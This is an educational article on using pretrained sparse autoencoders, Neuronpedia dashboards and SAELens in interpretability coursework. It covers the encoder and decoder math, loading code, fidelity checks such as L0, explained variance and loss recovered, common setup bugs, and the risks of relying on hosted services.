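# Pretrained sparse autoencoders and feature browsers in interpretability coursework

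## What a sparse autoencoder is and what a feature browser shows

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rebuilds the internal activity of a larger model from a few active units out of many thousands. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained models, hope to read those units as concepts, and students learn the method by trying to do the same. In Northeastern University's *Week 2*, a handout from the spring 2026 course Neural Mechanics, students search the website Neuronpedia for units related to humour, jokes and puns. They note each unit's number and layer, read the text snippets on which it is most active, and look for unrelated text that also activates it. They spend twenty minutes on this search and fifteen looking more closely at one promising unit. In the last twenty-five minutes, they add the unit's direction to the running model at strengths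 from 0.5 to 5, ask "What's a banana?", and check whether the answer gets funnier. The other main setting is ARENA, a bootcamp that trains engineers for AI safety research, where students load an SAE in Python and build the parts of a page like Neuronpedia's themselves.

To judge whether a unit deserves the name "humour", a student has to know where its number comes from.

### Tokens, activations and superposition

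A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that many introductory exercises use, has vectors of 768 numbers. Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, has vectors of 2,304. Every layer changes the vector, and the vector at one layer and one token position is called an *activation vector*. The text "The cat sat on the" has five tokens, so it has five activation vectors per layer.

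Layers change the vector by addition. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, each layer has an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position alone. Both read the current vector and add their output to it:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

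Here $h'_\ell$ is the vector after attention has added its part. The equation leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step, and the field survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also omits it. The running total, called the *residual stream*, equals the token's starting vector plus everything the attention and MLP modules have added so far. A student who reads it at one layer therefore sees the combined result of all the earlier ones.

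Looking for concepts in single neurons, the individual coordinates of an MLP's hidden layer, mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an Anthropic study that did much to popularise SAEs, describes a neuron in a one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron *polysemantic*. There is even less reason to expect one concept per coordinate in the residual stream, because no operation there treats individual coordinates as special.

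The usual explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. The overlap does little harm as long as few features are present at once. Northeastern's handout illustrates the idea in the plane with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal between them. This example exaggerates the overlap, because the diagonal has a cosine of 0.71 with each axis, whereas a space of 768 dimensions has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions.

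Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues show with a small example. Take one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally likely inputs, A, B, C and D, that occur one at a time and each have a different correct next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token correctly and must guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, although nothing is in superposition. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis for large language models. They add that methods like SAEs can return readable units even without superposition, so finding such units is weak evidence for the hypothesis.

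### The encoder, the decoder and the penalty

Suppose the hypothesis is roughly right. Then an activation vector $x$ should be close to a sum of a few directions taken from a long list:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction of length one, $f_i(x)$ is a nonnegative number that gives the direction's strength in this vector, and $b$ is a constant offset. A direction together with its strength is called a *latent*. In a widely used set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, each SAE has 24,576 latents for a 768-dimensional vector, or 32 per dimension. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 directions on the same 512-neuron layer.

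Even with the directions in hand, finding the strengths is hard, because there are far more unknowns than equations. The problem has a useful answer only because almost all the strengths are zero. Classical methods, which go by the name of dictionary learning, run a search for the right strengths on every new vector. An SAE replaces the search with one matrix multiplication and a simple cut-off, the *encoder*, and then rebuilds the vector with a second matrix, the *decoder*:

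$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d\, f(x) + b$$

The columns of $W_d$ are the directions $d_i$. Bricken and colleagues accepted this cruder method for two reasons. It scales, and they trained on 8 billion activation vectors. They also worried that a more powerful search might recover structure that the model itself cannot read out, whereas an SAE's encoder is about as powerful as one of the model's own MLP layers.

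Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small on average over a large body of text:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt vector. The second is an L1 sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Researchers want to limit L0, the number of latents active on a token. But a small change in a strength almost never changes that count, so gradient descent can't minimise it directly, and the penalty uses the sum of the strengths instead. The optimiser could then halve every strength and double the length of every decoder column, which would halve the penalty without changing the output or the number of active latents. Trainers prevent this by fixing each column's length at one.

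Neither term of the training loss measures whether a latent is interpretable or how it affects the model's predictions. Any readable latents are a by-product that researchers hoped for but did not train for directly. Because training ignores a latent's effect on the model's output, Bricken and colleagues use that effect as an independent check on its interpretation.

Released SAEs differ mainly in the cut-off. Write $a_i$ for the number that the encoder computes for latent $i$ before the cut-off.

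- *ReLU* returns $a_i$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise.
- *TopK* keeps the $k$ largest values on each token and sets the rest to 0. It needs no penalty, since $k$ fixes the sparsity directly. Barez and colleagues give the usual range of $k$ as 32 to 150.
- *JumpReLU* returns $a_i$ unchanged if it exceeds a threshold $\tau_i$ and 0 otherwise. Each latent learns its own threshold, and because a sudden jump has no usable slope, training relies on an approximate gradient.

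BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, limits the number of active latents across a whole batch of tokens, so one token may use more latents than another. After training, it switches to a single fixed threshold. Students are likely to meet ReLU in the older GPT-2 small SAEs and JumpReLU in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's set of SAEs for Gemma 2.

### A worked encoding

A two-dimensional example shows the difference between the cut-offs. Let the activation be (1.2, 1.6) and let the SAE have three latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). To keep the arithmetic short, the offset $b$ is zero and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, so each $a_i$ is the dot product of the activation and that latent's direction. For the third latent, it is 1.2 × 0.6 + 1.6 × 0.8 = 0.72 + 1.28 = 2.0.

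| Latent | Direction | Dot product | ReLU, no bias | ReLU, bias −1.7 | JumpReLU, threshold 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Rebuilt vector | | | (2.4, 3.2) | (0.18, 0.24) | (1.2, 1.6) |

Without a bias, all three latents are active because their directions overlap, and the reconstruction is twice the original vector. A bias of −1.7 turns off the first two, which makes the representation sparse, but it also reduces the third from 2.0 to 0.3. The reconstruction is then 0.3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.18, 0.24), which has the right direction but only 15% of the right length. JumpReLU uses 1.7 only as a threshold, so the third latent keeps its full value of 2.0, and 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) gives back the original exactly. TopK with $k$ = 1 gives the same result here.

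This loss of size is called *shrinkage*. A real SAE has separate encoder weights and can partly compensate. Multiplying the third latent's encoder row and bias by 6.67 would turn the 0.3 into 2.0, but an input 1.5 times as strong, (1.8, 2.4), would then give about 8.7 instead of 3.0. A ReLU is a straight line above its cut-off, and no straight line can both start from zero at 1.7 and equal the true strength everywhere above it.

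The L1 penalty also shrinks strengths, even with an ideal encoder. Suppose only the third latent is active, with a true strength of 2. If the SAE assigns it strength $z$, the loss is $(2 - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = 2 - \lambda/2$, or 1.5 when λ = 1. A student who reads an activation of 1.5 from an SAE trained this way should treat it as an underestimate of unknown size and should not compare it with a value from another SAE.

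The vector (1.2, 1.6) in the example also equals 1.2 × (1, 0) + 1.6 × (0, 1), so the first two latents could rebuild it just as well. Their penalty would be 2.8λ, against 2.0λ for the third latent alone, so training pushes towards the single latent. One latent would still have the lower penalty if the model had written two separate features into the stream that merely tend to appear in the same texts. That latent would then describe a regularity in the training text, and the model would contain no single feature to match it.

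### Latents and features

That possibility is why exercises use "feature" and "latent" as separate terms. Interpretability writing has long used "feature" for three things, which Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind separates in *‘Feature’ is overloaded terminology*: a property of the text, such as being in English; the pattern of activity with which a network represents that property; and an entry in an SAE's list of directions. When one word covers all three, "the model has a humour feature" may mean only that a website has a page titled "humour". Smith objects that this usage assumes the SAE's entries match the network's own representations, which is the question under investigation. His team prefers "latent" for the SAE's unit and adopted the term in its report on Gemma Scope. He would ask separately whether a network represents numbers, in what form and at which layer, and whether some latent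 in a particular SAE picks out that representation.

ARENA also distinguishes strictly between features and latents, according to *SAEs on real models* in arena-in-12-weeks, an unofficial study companion to the bootcamp. A feature is a property of the data, such as a text mentioning a bridge, while a latent is a direction that the SAE learned. A student who writes "the bridge feature fires here" instead of "latent 11,758 fires here" has already assumed what the latent represents, which is the question the exercise poses.

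Barez and colleagues define "feature" more strictly, as a structure in activation space whose activation predicts a concept and also has a causal bearing on it, so that turning it up or down changes the related behaviour. A page of convincing text snippets is evidence only for the first condition.

Other sources use terms more loosely, so students who move between them have to translate. Northeastern's handout and much of Neuronpedia use "feature" for the SAE's unit. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025), an illustrated introduction from Google, uses "latent" for the whole sparse vector and "latent neurons" for its entries.

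### SAELens

Most coursework runs its SAEs through SAELens, a Python library for training SAEs and using ones trained by others. A student installs it with one command, then calls a loading function with the name of a published set and the name of an SAE within it. The function downloads the weights and returns an object whose `encode` and `decode` methods carry out the two equations above. For a text of 128 tokens and a Gemma 2 2B SAE with 16,384 latents, `encode` takes a 128 × 2,304 table of activations and returns a 128 × 16,384 table of latents, nearly all of them zero. `decode` converts the latents back into a 128 × 2,304 table. The activations can come from any PyTorch model, but SAELens integrates most closely with TransformerLens, a library that names every internal activation of a model so that a program can read or change it. With both libraries, half a dozen lines of code are enough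 to list the five latents most active on the last token of "The Golden Gate Bridge".

SourcePulse's catalogue entry, *SAELens by decoderesearch*, lists Joseph Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin as the library's maintainers. The code is in the GitHub account of Decode Research, an organisation that builds infrastructure for AI safety research. Bloom co-founded it and has since moved to the UK AI Security Institute, where he runs a team that evaluates models by examining their internals.

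### Neuronpedia and the dashboard

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia in 2023, at first for volunteers to write explanations of individual neurons. SAEs changed its purpose. In early 2024 Bloom released twelve SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 small, and Lin put them on the site under the code `res-jb`, short for "Residuals by Joseph Bloom", which students still type to load them. The site now holds more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and related data for models from GPT-2 small to Gemma 4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Visitors can search over 50 million latents and other vectors. The site also runs models live, so students can steer them in the browser without writing code. Its backers include Decode Research, Open Philanthropy and Anthropic.

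Neuronpedia's page for each latent, called a *dashboard*, derives from Anthropic's 2023 work. Bricken and colleagues published browsable pages for the latents of 90 SAEs trained on a small Anthropic model. Each page shows text examples that activate the latent beside the output tokens that the latent makes more or less likely. Callum McDougall, who also wrote ARENA's SAE exercises, reproduced the format in an open-source library, sae-vis, so that anyone with an SAE could generate such pages. McDougall also added a second view that lists the latents most relevant to a given prompt. Neuronpedia built its pages on sae-vis. McDougall has since stopped actively maintaining the library, and Decode Research continues it in a fork, *SAEDashboard* (2024), which produces data in the format Neuronpedia needs.

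A dashboard today has these parts:

- the *top activating examples*, text snippets on which the latent is most active;
- the *logit effects*, the output tokens that its direction most raises or lowers;
- the *activation density*, the share of tokens on which it is active at all;
- one or more *automated labels*, short descriptions by a language model that has seen some of the examples;
- a box in which the student types new text and sees whether the latent responds;
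- a list of the latents whose directions are most similar;
- a configuration panel, which identifies the SAE and the text behind the page.

Students see the labels first, and two labels on the same page can disagree. On Neuronpedia, latent 11,758 in the layer 7 SAE of the `res-jb` set has one label from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which describes place names with a possible link to sports or events in arenas, and another from GPT-4o mini, which describes mentions of the word "Arena". A sentence about a match at Wembley Stadium might well activate the latent if the first label is right, but should not if the second is. A student can test this by typing the sentence into the box on the page.

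The configuration panel draws less attention, but the settings it lists limit what the rest of the page can show. For latent 16,513 of the layer 9 SAE in the same set, the Neuronpedia panel lists a hook point (the named place in the model where the SAE reads) at the input to layer 9. It also lists the source of the examples, which is 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each (about 3.1 million tokens) from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. If a latent responds to something that rarely appears in that sample, the page will have few good examples of it or none. Latent numbers are specific to each SAE, so latent 16,513 in the layer 8 SAE is an unrelated unit.

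## Choosing, loading and checking a released autoencoder

An assignment has to specify which SAE it uses before students look anything up. Three suites cover most coursework: Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small, Gemma Scope for Gemma 2, and Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma 3.

### Three suites

Bloom's set has the release name `gpt2-small-res-jb`. Each of its twelve SAEs has 24,576 latents and a ReLU activation, and takes as input the residual stream just before one layer, which TransformerLens calls `resid_pre`. The hook point for layer 2, for example, is `blocks.2.hook_resid_pre`. Bloom trained the SAEs with an L1 penalty on about 300 million tokens of OpenWebText. Neuronpedia's *gpt2-small · 2-res-jb* page lists a context size of 128, so GPT-2 processed the text in pieces of 128 tokens.

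Google DeepMind (2024) released Gemma Scope on 31 July. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) describes more than 400 SAEs in the main release, and over 2,000 counting the versions with different sparsity. They cover every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and three layers of the 27B model. Each SAE reads the attention output, the MLP output, or the residual stream after the MLP. For the 2B model's residual stream, every layer has SAEs with 16,384 and 65,536 latents. Layer 12 has every power of two from 16,384 to about a million, which makes it the natural layer for comparing sizes. All the SAEs use JumpReLU with an L0 penalty, so they avoid the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes. They were trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, with text from the same distribution as the pretraining data of the first Gemma models.

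Google DeepMind (2025) followed with Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December 2025. It covers Gemma 3 at 270 million, 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, at the same three places in every layer. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (*Gemma Scope 2*, 2025) trained the base-model SAEs on text like Gemma 3's pretraining data, then finetuned a copy of each for the chat version of the same model, using its responses to prompts from two public collections of conversations. Beginners can skip the suite's transcoders, which imitate an MLP's computation instead of rebuilding a vector, and its models that span several layers.

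| | GPT-2 small (`res-jb`) | Gemma Scope, 2B model | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual hook point | input to each layer | output of each layer | output of each layer |
| Latents per residual SAE | 24,576 | 16,384 or 65,536 at every layer; up to about 1 million at layers 5, 12 and 19 | 16,384 or 262,144 at every layer; up to about 1 million at four layers |
| Cut-off | ReLU | JumpReLU | JumpReLU |
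| Training text | OpenWebText | like Gemma 1's pretraining text | like Gemma 3's pretraining text, plus chat for chat models |
| Versions for chat models | none | none (some for 9B) | all |

Gemma Scope 2 labels its SAEs by target L0, but Google's sources define the labels slightly differently. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* gives 10–20 for "small", 30–60 for "medium" and 90–150 for "big", while Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the download page for one of the chat models, calls the top class "large" and starts it at 60. Google DeepMind recommends the 262,144-latent size at medium L0 for most purposes. The medium SAEs exist only for some layers (*Beyond a Bag of Features*, 2026). In the 4B model those are layers 9, 17, 22 and 29. The width names "256k" and "262k" both mean 262,144 latents.

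For a class without graphics cards, GPT-2 small is the obvious choice, since a laptop can run both the model and its SAEs. Its ReLU SAEs also show shrinkage clearly. However, it is a weak model from 2019 that was not trained to follow instructions, so a student who steers it towards humour may not be able to tell a joke from incoherence. Gemma 2 2B writes much better English, and its SAEs come in a range of widths and sparsities that allows exercises the GPT-2 set doesn't. Gemma Scope 2 suits assignments about chat behaviour, such as refusals.

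The older Gemma 2 suite still has better software support for beginners. SAELens loads Gemma 3 through a beta interface. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) focuses on safety-related latents in the 27B chat model, and the site directs newcomers to its original Gemma Scope demo first. That may change, because Google DeepMind has said that ARENA's material will move to Gemma Scope 2. According to Google's *Gemma Scope* documentation, the Gemma 2 suite will remain available. A first course that has graphics cards loses little by staying with Gemma 2 2B.

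### Memory and the cost of training

An SAE consists almost entirely of its two matrices, each with one row or column per latent. With $m$ latents and vectors of length $d$, at 32-bit precision (4 bytes per number), it needs about

$$2 \times m \times d \times 4 \ \text{bytes}.$$

The weights of a GPT-2 small SAE take 2 × 24,576 × 768 × 4 bytes, or 151 MB. The smallest Gemma 2 2B SAE needs 2 × 16,384 × 2,304 × 4 bytes, or 302 MB. A Gemma 2 2B SAE with about a million latents (1,048,576) needs 19 GB, more than a 16 GB graphics card can hold even before the student loads Gemma. At Gemma Scope 2's recommended width, an SAE takes 1.3 GB for the 270M model, whose vectors have 640 numbers, and 5.4 GB for the 4B model, whose vectors have 2,560. Students can halve these figures by using 16-bit numbers. Lieberum and colleagues found little loss of quality when they ran their SAEs in bfloat16, a common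 16-bit format.

Training an SAE takes far more data and computation than loading a released one. Lieberum and colleagues trained a 16,384-latent SAE on 4 billion activation vectors, which take up about 37 TB at 2,304 four-byte numbers each. Across the whole project, they saved about 20 pebibytes of activations (roughly 22,000 TB) and used over 20% as much computation as it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

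In 2026, Christopher Potts, a linguist and AI researcher at Stanford University, used that last figure to estimate the cost in dollars. He took 3.14 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3, which gives 6.3 × 10²² for Gemma Scope. He assumed Google's TPU v5e chips or something similar, with a peak of 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, running at half that speed. The work then takes 175,000 chip-hours, which cost $210,000 to $350,000 at cloud prices of $1.20 to $2.00 an hour. At a quarter of the peak speed, the estimate would double. Half is plausible, since Lieberum and colleagues report 50.8% for one carefully tuned run. But the true cost was probably higher, because Potts assumed 16-bit arithmetic where the project used 32-bit, and he left out the cost of running Gemma to produce the activations and of storing them.

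That price bought over 2,000 SAEs, an average of less than $200 each, although the largest cost far more than the smallest. A department can afford to train a single small SAE. Bloom needed about three hours to train one with 25,000 latents on GPT-2 small. Classes load a released SAE mainly because thousands of other people have used it, Neuronpedia has a page for each latent, and two students who write about its latent 11,758 mean the same unit. A class that trains its own SAE has none of these advantages and also has to deal with latents that never activate or activate on nearly every token. Bloom expected the learning rate, the penalty and the amount of text to need retuning for each new model.

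### Loading an SAE and encoding a text

SAELens is now at version 6, and the following program runs the whole procedure on Gemma 2 2B.

```python
from sae_lens import SAE, HookedSAETransformer

device = "cuda"
release = "gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical"
sae_id = "layer_12/width_16k/canonical"

lm = HookedSAETransformer.from_pretrained_no_processing(
    "gemma-2-2b", device=device)
sae = SAE.from_pretrained(release, sae_id, device=device)
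hook = sae.cfg.metadata.hook_name

tokens = lm.to_tokens("The match at Wembley ended in a draw")
_, cache = lm.run_with_cache(tokens)
x = cache[hook]        # 1 × tokens × 2,304
f = sae.encode(x)      # 1 × tokens × 16,384
x_hat = sae.decode(f)  # 1 × tokens × 2,304
```

The release name identifies a suite of SAEs trained on the residual stream (`res`) of Gemma 2 2B, in its pretrained (`pt`) rather than chat version. The identifier picks one SAE from the suite, here the one at layer 12 with 16,384 latents. The program does not check that the model matches the release, so students should print `sae.cfg.metadata.model_name` and compare. Reading the hook name, here `blocks.12.hook_resid_post`, from the same metadata is safer than typing it, because a typed name could point to the wrong layer. `run_with_cache` runs the model and keeps its internal activations. The program passes the activations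 at the hook point to `encode` and the result to `decode`.

For GPT-2 small, the release is `gpt2-small-res-jb`, the identifier is something like `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre`, and the model is `gpt2-small`. Gemma 3 needs a different model wrapper, `SAETransformerBridge`, and version 3 of TransformerLens. Students who prefer Hugging Face's Transformers library can use it to extract the activations, then pass them directly to `encode`, as SAELens' *Usage Guide* shows.

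Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res* defines the *canonical* SAE for each layer and width as the one whose average L0 is closest to 100. The label doesn't mean that the SAE is official or the best of the several available, though Google expects it to be "reasonably useful for most tasks". Its L0 may not be very close to 100. The layer 12 SAE in the program above activates about 80 latents per token. Someone who needs a sparser or denser SAE has to load it by its own L0 from the full release, where identifiers end in names like `average_l0_71`. A student who reports finding "the" latent for a concept in the canonical SAE has searched only one of several dictionaries for the same activations, and that one was chosen only by its L0.

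Code copied from older pages often causes trouble. Before SAELens version 6, `from_pretrained` returned the SAE, its settings and a table of how often each latent is active. It now returns only the SAE. According to SAELens, the old form with three variables still works but gives a deprecation warning. Google's download page for the Gemma 3 4B chat SAEs still uses the old form and gives the release name as `gemma-scope-2-4b-it-resid_post`, while the SAELens guide lists it as `gemma-scope-2-4b-it-res`. The page's example also uses layer 12, although the 4B model's four-layer set has no SAE there, and the page describes one folder as trained on the 270M model. The instructor should run every loading line before the class does, then keep the same library version for the term. Versions change quickly enough for this to matter. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient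 flow* (2026), for example, lists SAELens 6.51.1 for training its own SAEs and 6.24.6 for its Gemma reference environment.

### Three checks before any interpretation

A program that runs without an error may still be feeding the SAE the wrong vectors. The encoder will return some active latents for almost any input, and each has a page with a label. Three numbers can be used to check whether the SAE is working as its makers intended. Each is an average over many tokens, so students should compute them on at least a few hundred passages of ordinary text.

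For *L0*, the student averages the count of active latents over $T$ tokens:

$$L_0 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \#\{\, i : f_i(x_t) > 0 \,\}.$$

*Explained variance* compares the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \bar{x} \rVert^2}.$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, an SAE that does no better than predicting the mean activation $\bar{x}$ scores 0, and a broken setup can score below 0. Lieberum and colleagues report one minus this quantity as the *fraction of variance unexplained*. Forgetting to subtract $\bar{x}$ inflates the score, because activation vectors share a large common component. For the layer 12 SAE above, the published statistics imply that this mistake would raise the score from 0.75 to about 0.84.

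*Loss recovered* measures what the error does to the model's predictions. A language model's loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next; the unit is the nat. The student measures it three times: with the model untouched, with the SAE's reconstruction put in place of the activation (splicing in the SAE), and with the activation set to zero. Then

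$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{clean}}}.$$

If the loss is 3.3 for the untouched model, 3.5 with the SAE spliced in and 10.9 with the activation zeroed, the score is (10.9 − 3.5) / (10.9 − 3.3) = 7.4 / 7.6, or 97%.

Despite that high score, the loss has risen by 0.2 nats. The geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the right tokens falls from e^−3.3 = 3.7% to e^−3.5 = 3.0%, a drop of about a fifth. The score stays high because it is measured against a model with its residual stream zeroed, which does slightly worse than guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens (a loss of ln 50,257 = 10.8). Nearly any SAE does well against that baseline. One that raised the loss to 4.4, more than a nat above the untouched model's, would still score 86%. Students should therefore report the rise in loss beside the percentage.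 Lieberum and colleagues call this rise *delta loss* and use it as their main measure of fidelity.

A student needs reference values for the same SAE to judge these numbers. Bloom published them for his GPT-2 small SAEs, and Neuronpedia lists them for the Gemma SAE in the program above under *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*.

| | GPT-2 small, layer 8 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 65 | 80 |
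| Explained variance | 93% | 75% |
| Loss, untouched model | 3.3 | 2.94 |
| Loss with the SAE | 3.45 | 3.05 |
| Rise in loss | 0.15 | 0.11 |

The Gemma SAE explains much less of the variance, yet it raises the model's prediction loss slightly less. Low explained variance alone therefore doesn't show that an SAE is bad, and students should compare their result with the published value for the same SAE. Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs on the residual stream raise the loss more than SAEs on MLP or attention outputs that explain a similar share of the variance. They suggest that this is because every later layer reads the residual stream, whereas a single module's output is a small part of it.

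Two entries on the Neuronpedia page can mislead. The page lists the dataset as `pile-uncopyrighted`, a public text collection, but Lieberum and colleagues trained on text like Gemma 1's pretraining data. It also lists the activation function as ReLU, but the correct function is JumpReLU, which the page gives as the architecture a few lines above.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

Even when all three numbers match, a part of every activation vector lies outside the SAE's account:

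$$x = \hat{x} + e.$$

The remainder $e$ is about 40% as long as the activation vector, based on Neuronpedia's figures for Gemma 2 2B at layer 12. Activation vectors there have an average length of 149 and reconstructions 138, with a cosine of 0.92 between them, which implies a remainder about 58 long. The 80 active latents have strengths that add up to 532, an average of 6.6 each. A latent whose direction has length one adds a vector as long as its strength, so the remainder is about nine times as long as the contribution of a typical active latent.

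This limits what a student can conclude from a failed search. If no latent responds to puns, the model may have no representation of puns, or the SAE may have failed to learn one that exists, in which case the information may be in $e$. The student can only tell which is true by examining the activations. A larger SAE may not resolve the question either. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, which introduced the company's own SAEs, cites early evidence that SAE size alone does not explain incomplete reconstruction.

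A model with an SAE spliced in predicts slightly worse than the original, which can distort conclusions about the model's behaviour. Suppose splicing raises the loss from 3.3 to 3.5, and switching off one latent raises it further to 3.53. The latent accounts for 0.03 nats, but comparing 3.53 with 3.3 would attribute 0.23 nats to it, almost eight times as much. With `use_error_term` set to true, SAELens avoids this problem by adding the reconstruction error $e$ back after decoding. The activation is then exactly the original until the student changes a latent, so any difference in the output comes from that change.

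Low reconstruction error also doesn't prove that the latents match the model's own features. *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, a LessWrong post, treats reconstruction and sparsity as proxies for the real aim of recovering the causal variables the model uses. The three checks show only that the SAE is running properly on the activations it was made for.

### Common faults and their symptoms

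The error term also gives the quickest test of the code. When it is included and no latent is changed, the loss must equal the original model's loss. If it does not, the bug is in the code, not the SAE. If the losses match but explained variance is far below the published value, the SAE is probably receiving the wrong activations.

When an SAE reconstructs activations poorly, the most likely cause is a wrong layer or hook point. Every layer of Gemma 2 2B produces vectors of 2,304 numbers, so an SAE for layer 12 will run on activations from layer 20 without raising an error, but explained variance drops sharply. A mistake of one layer is harder to notice, because neighbouring layers have similar activations. It is also easy to make, because Bloom's SAEs read the input to a layer and Gemma Scope's residual SAEs read the output. "Layer 8" therefore means the stream before layer 8 in Bloom's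 suite and after it in Gemma Scope. The Transformers library can cause the same mistake, because its list of hidden states starts with the token embeddings, which puts the output of layer 12 at index 13. Students can check by also running the SAE on the layers on either side. Reconstruction should be best at the hook point in the metadata.

A mismatch in weight processing is harder to notice. By default, TransformerLens changes a model's weights when it loads them, in ways that preserve the predictions but alter the internal activations. An SAE trained on differently processed activations then reconstructs badly, even though the model on its own has the right loss and writes normal text. SAELens recommends `from_pretrained_no_processing` because most SAEs were trained on unprocessed activations. Older SAEs such as Bloom's may be exceptions, so a student can load GPT-2 small both ways and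 keep the version whose explained variance and loss match those Bloom reported.

The beginning-of-sequence token, which many models expect before the text, distorts averages. Special tokens often have very long activation vectors, and Lieberum and colleagues left this token out of training, so their SAEs never learned to reconstruct it. If a prompt has seven tokens with 80 active latents each and a beginning-of-sequence token with 3,000, the average L0 is 445, and the latents at the top of the student's list may be ones that respond only to the start of a text. The usual practice is to keep the token in the input, because removing it changes the activations of all the tokens after it, and to exclude its position from the calculations. The October 2026 paper that lists SAELens 6.51.1 does this for its Gemma documents and also excludes any padding. In the program above, this means computing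 averages on `x[:, 1:]` and `f[:, 1:]`. Neuronpedia's search has a button that hides the token.

SAEs can also perform poorly on texts longer than those used in training. When Bloom released the GPT-2 set, another researcher tried to reproduce the published statistics and got a loss of 4.38 at layer 7, where Bloom reported 3.45, and 6.45 at layer 1, where Bloom reported 3.33. Both had used the same SAEs and, eventually, the same kind of text. They suspected wrong hooks and coding errors before finding that Bloom had measured on passages of 128 tokens and the other researcher on longer ones. With the shorter limit, the results agreed. A student who pastes a whole newspaper article into a GPT-2 exercise will have the same problem after about the first paragraph. Performance also depends on the kind of text. Lieberum and colleagues found that their SAEs did worse on Europarl, a collection of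 European Parliament proceedings, and better on mathematics problems.

A base-model SAE can work fairly well on a chat model. Gemma Scope has chat-model SAEs only for the 9B model, so students with the 2B chat model must use the base ones. Lieberum and colleagues tested base SAEs on 1,024 responses generated by the 9B chat model. These SAEs raised the model's loss almost as little as SAEs trained on it, though they appeared to leave somewhat more variance unexplained. They speculate that chat training mostly changes the weight of existing features and adds a few new ones that matter little for predicting the next token. If so, a missing latent for a chat-specific behaviour such as refusal would be hard to detect from the loss, and Gemma Scope 2's chat versions are the better choice for studying such behaviours. The special tokens that mark whose turn it is need the same care as the beginning-of-sequence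 token, because the ones that open the user's turn also have unusually long activation vectors.

### Relying on hosted services

All these checks run on the student's own copy of the SAE, so a class that works only through a website can't perform them. Such a class also depends on the site's owners to keep the site running. In 2024, Goodfire released SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B, a model far too large for a classroom computer, through an online service. Visitors could browse a map of the latents and steer the model in a playground, and programmers could do the same from their own code through an API. In February 2026, Goodfire added a notice to its release announcement saying that the SAE demo and the API were deprecated. Any exercise built on them needs a replacement, and students can no longer repeat the announcement's demonstration that turning up one latent makes the model talk like a pirate.

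A hosted service can also restrict what students see. Goodfire removed about 3.5% of the latents from its 70B SAE and about 30% from its Llama 3.1 8B SAE, some because they represented harmful content and others because they never activated. A student who searched there for violence and found nothing would have learned little about the model, because the relevant latents may have been removed.

Neuronpedia carries less risk, because the weights of the SAEs it displays are in public repositories, and Google DeepMind's come with a licence that allows copying. But Neuronpedia also adds and removes functions. Its *gemma-2b* page, for the first Gemma model and a set of SAEs that Bloom published in May 2024, is now marked as unlisted, and live inference is switched off. Students can still read stored examples there, but they can't test whether a latent responds to a new sentence.

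Before term, an instructor can download the SAE weights, model and dashboards that the assignment uses, in case they become unavailable online, and test the exercise with the network disconnected. Students should identify every latent by model, release name, SAE identifier and number, and record the library version, since a web link will not be enough if the page disappears.

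## Reading a latent's dashboard beyond its top examples

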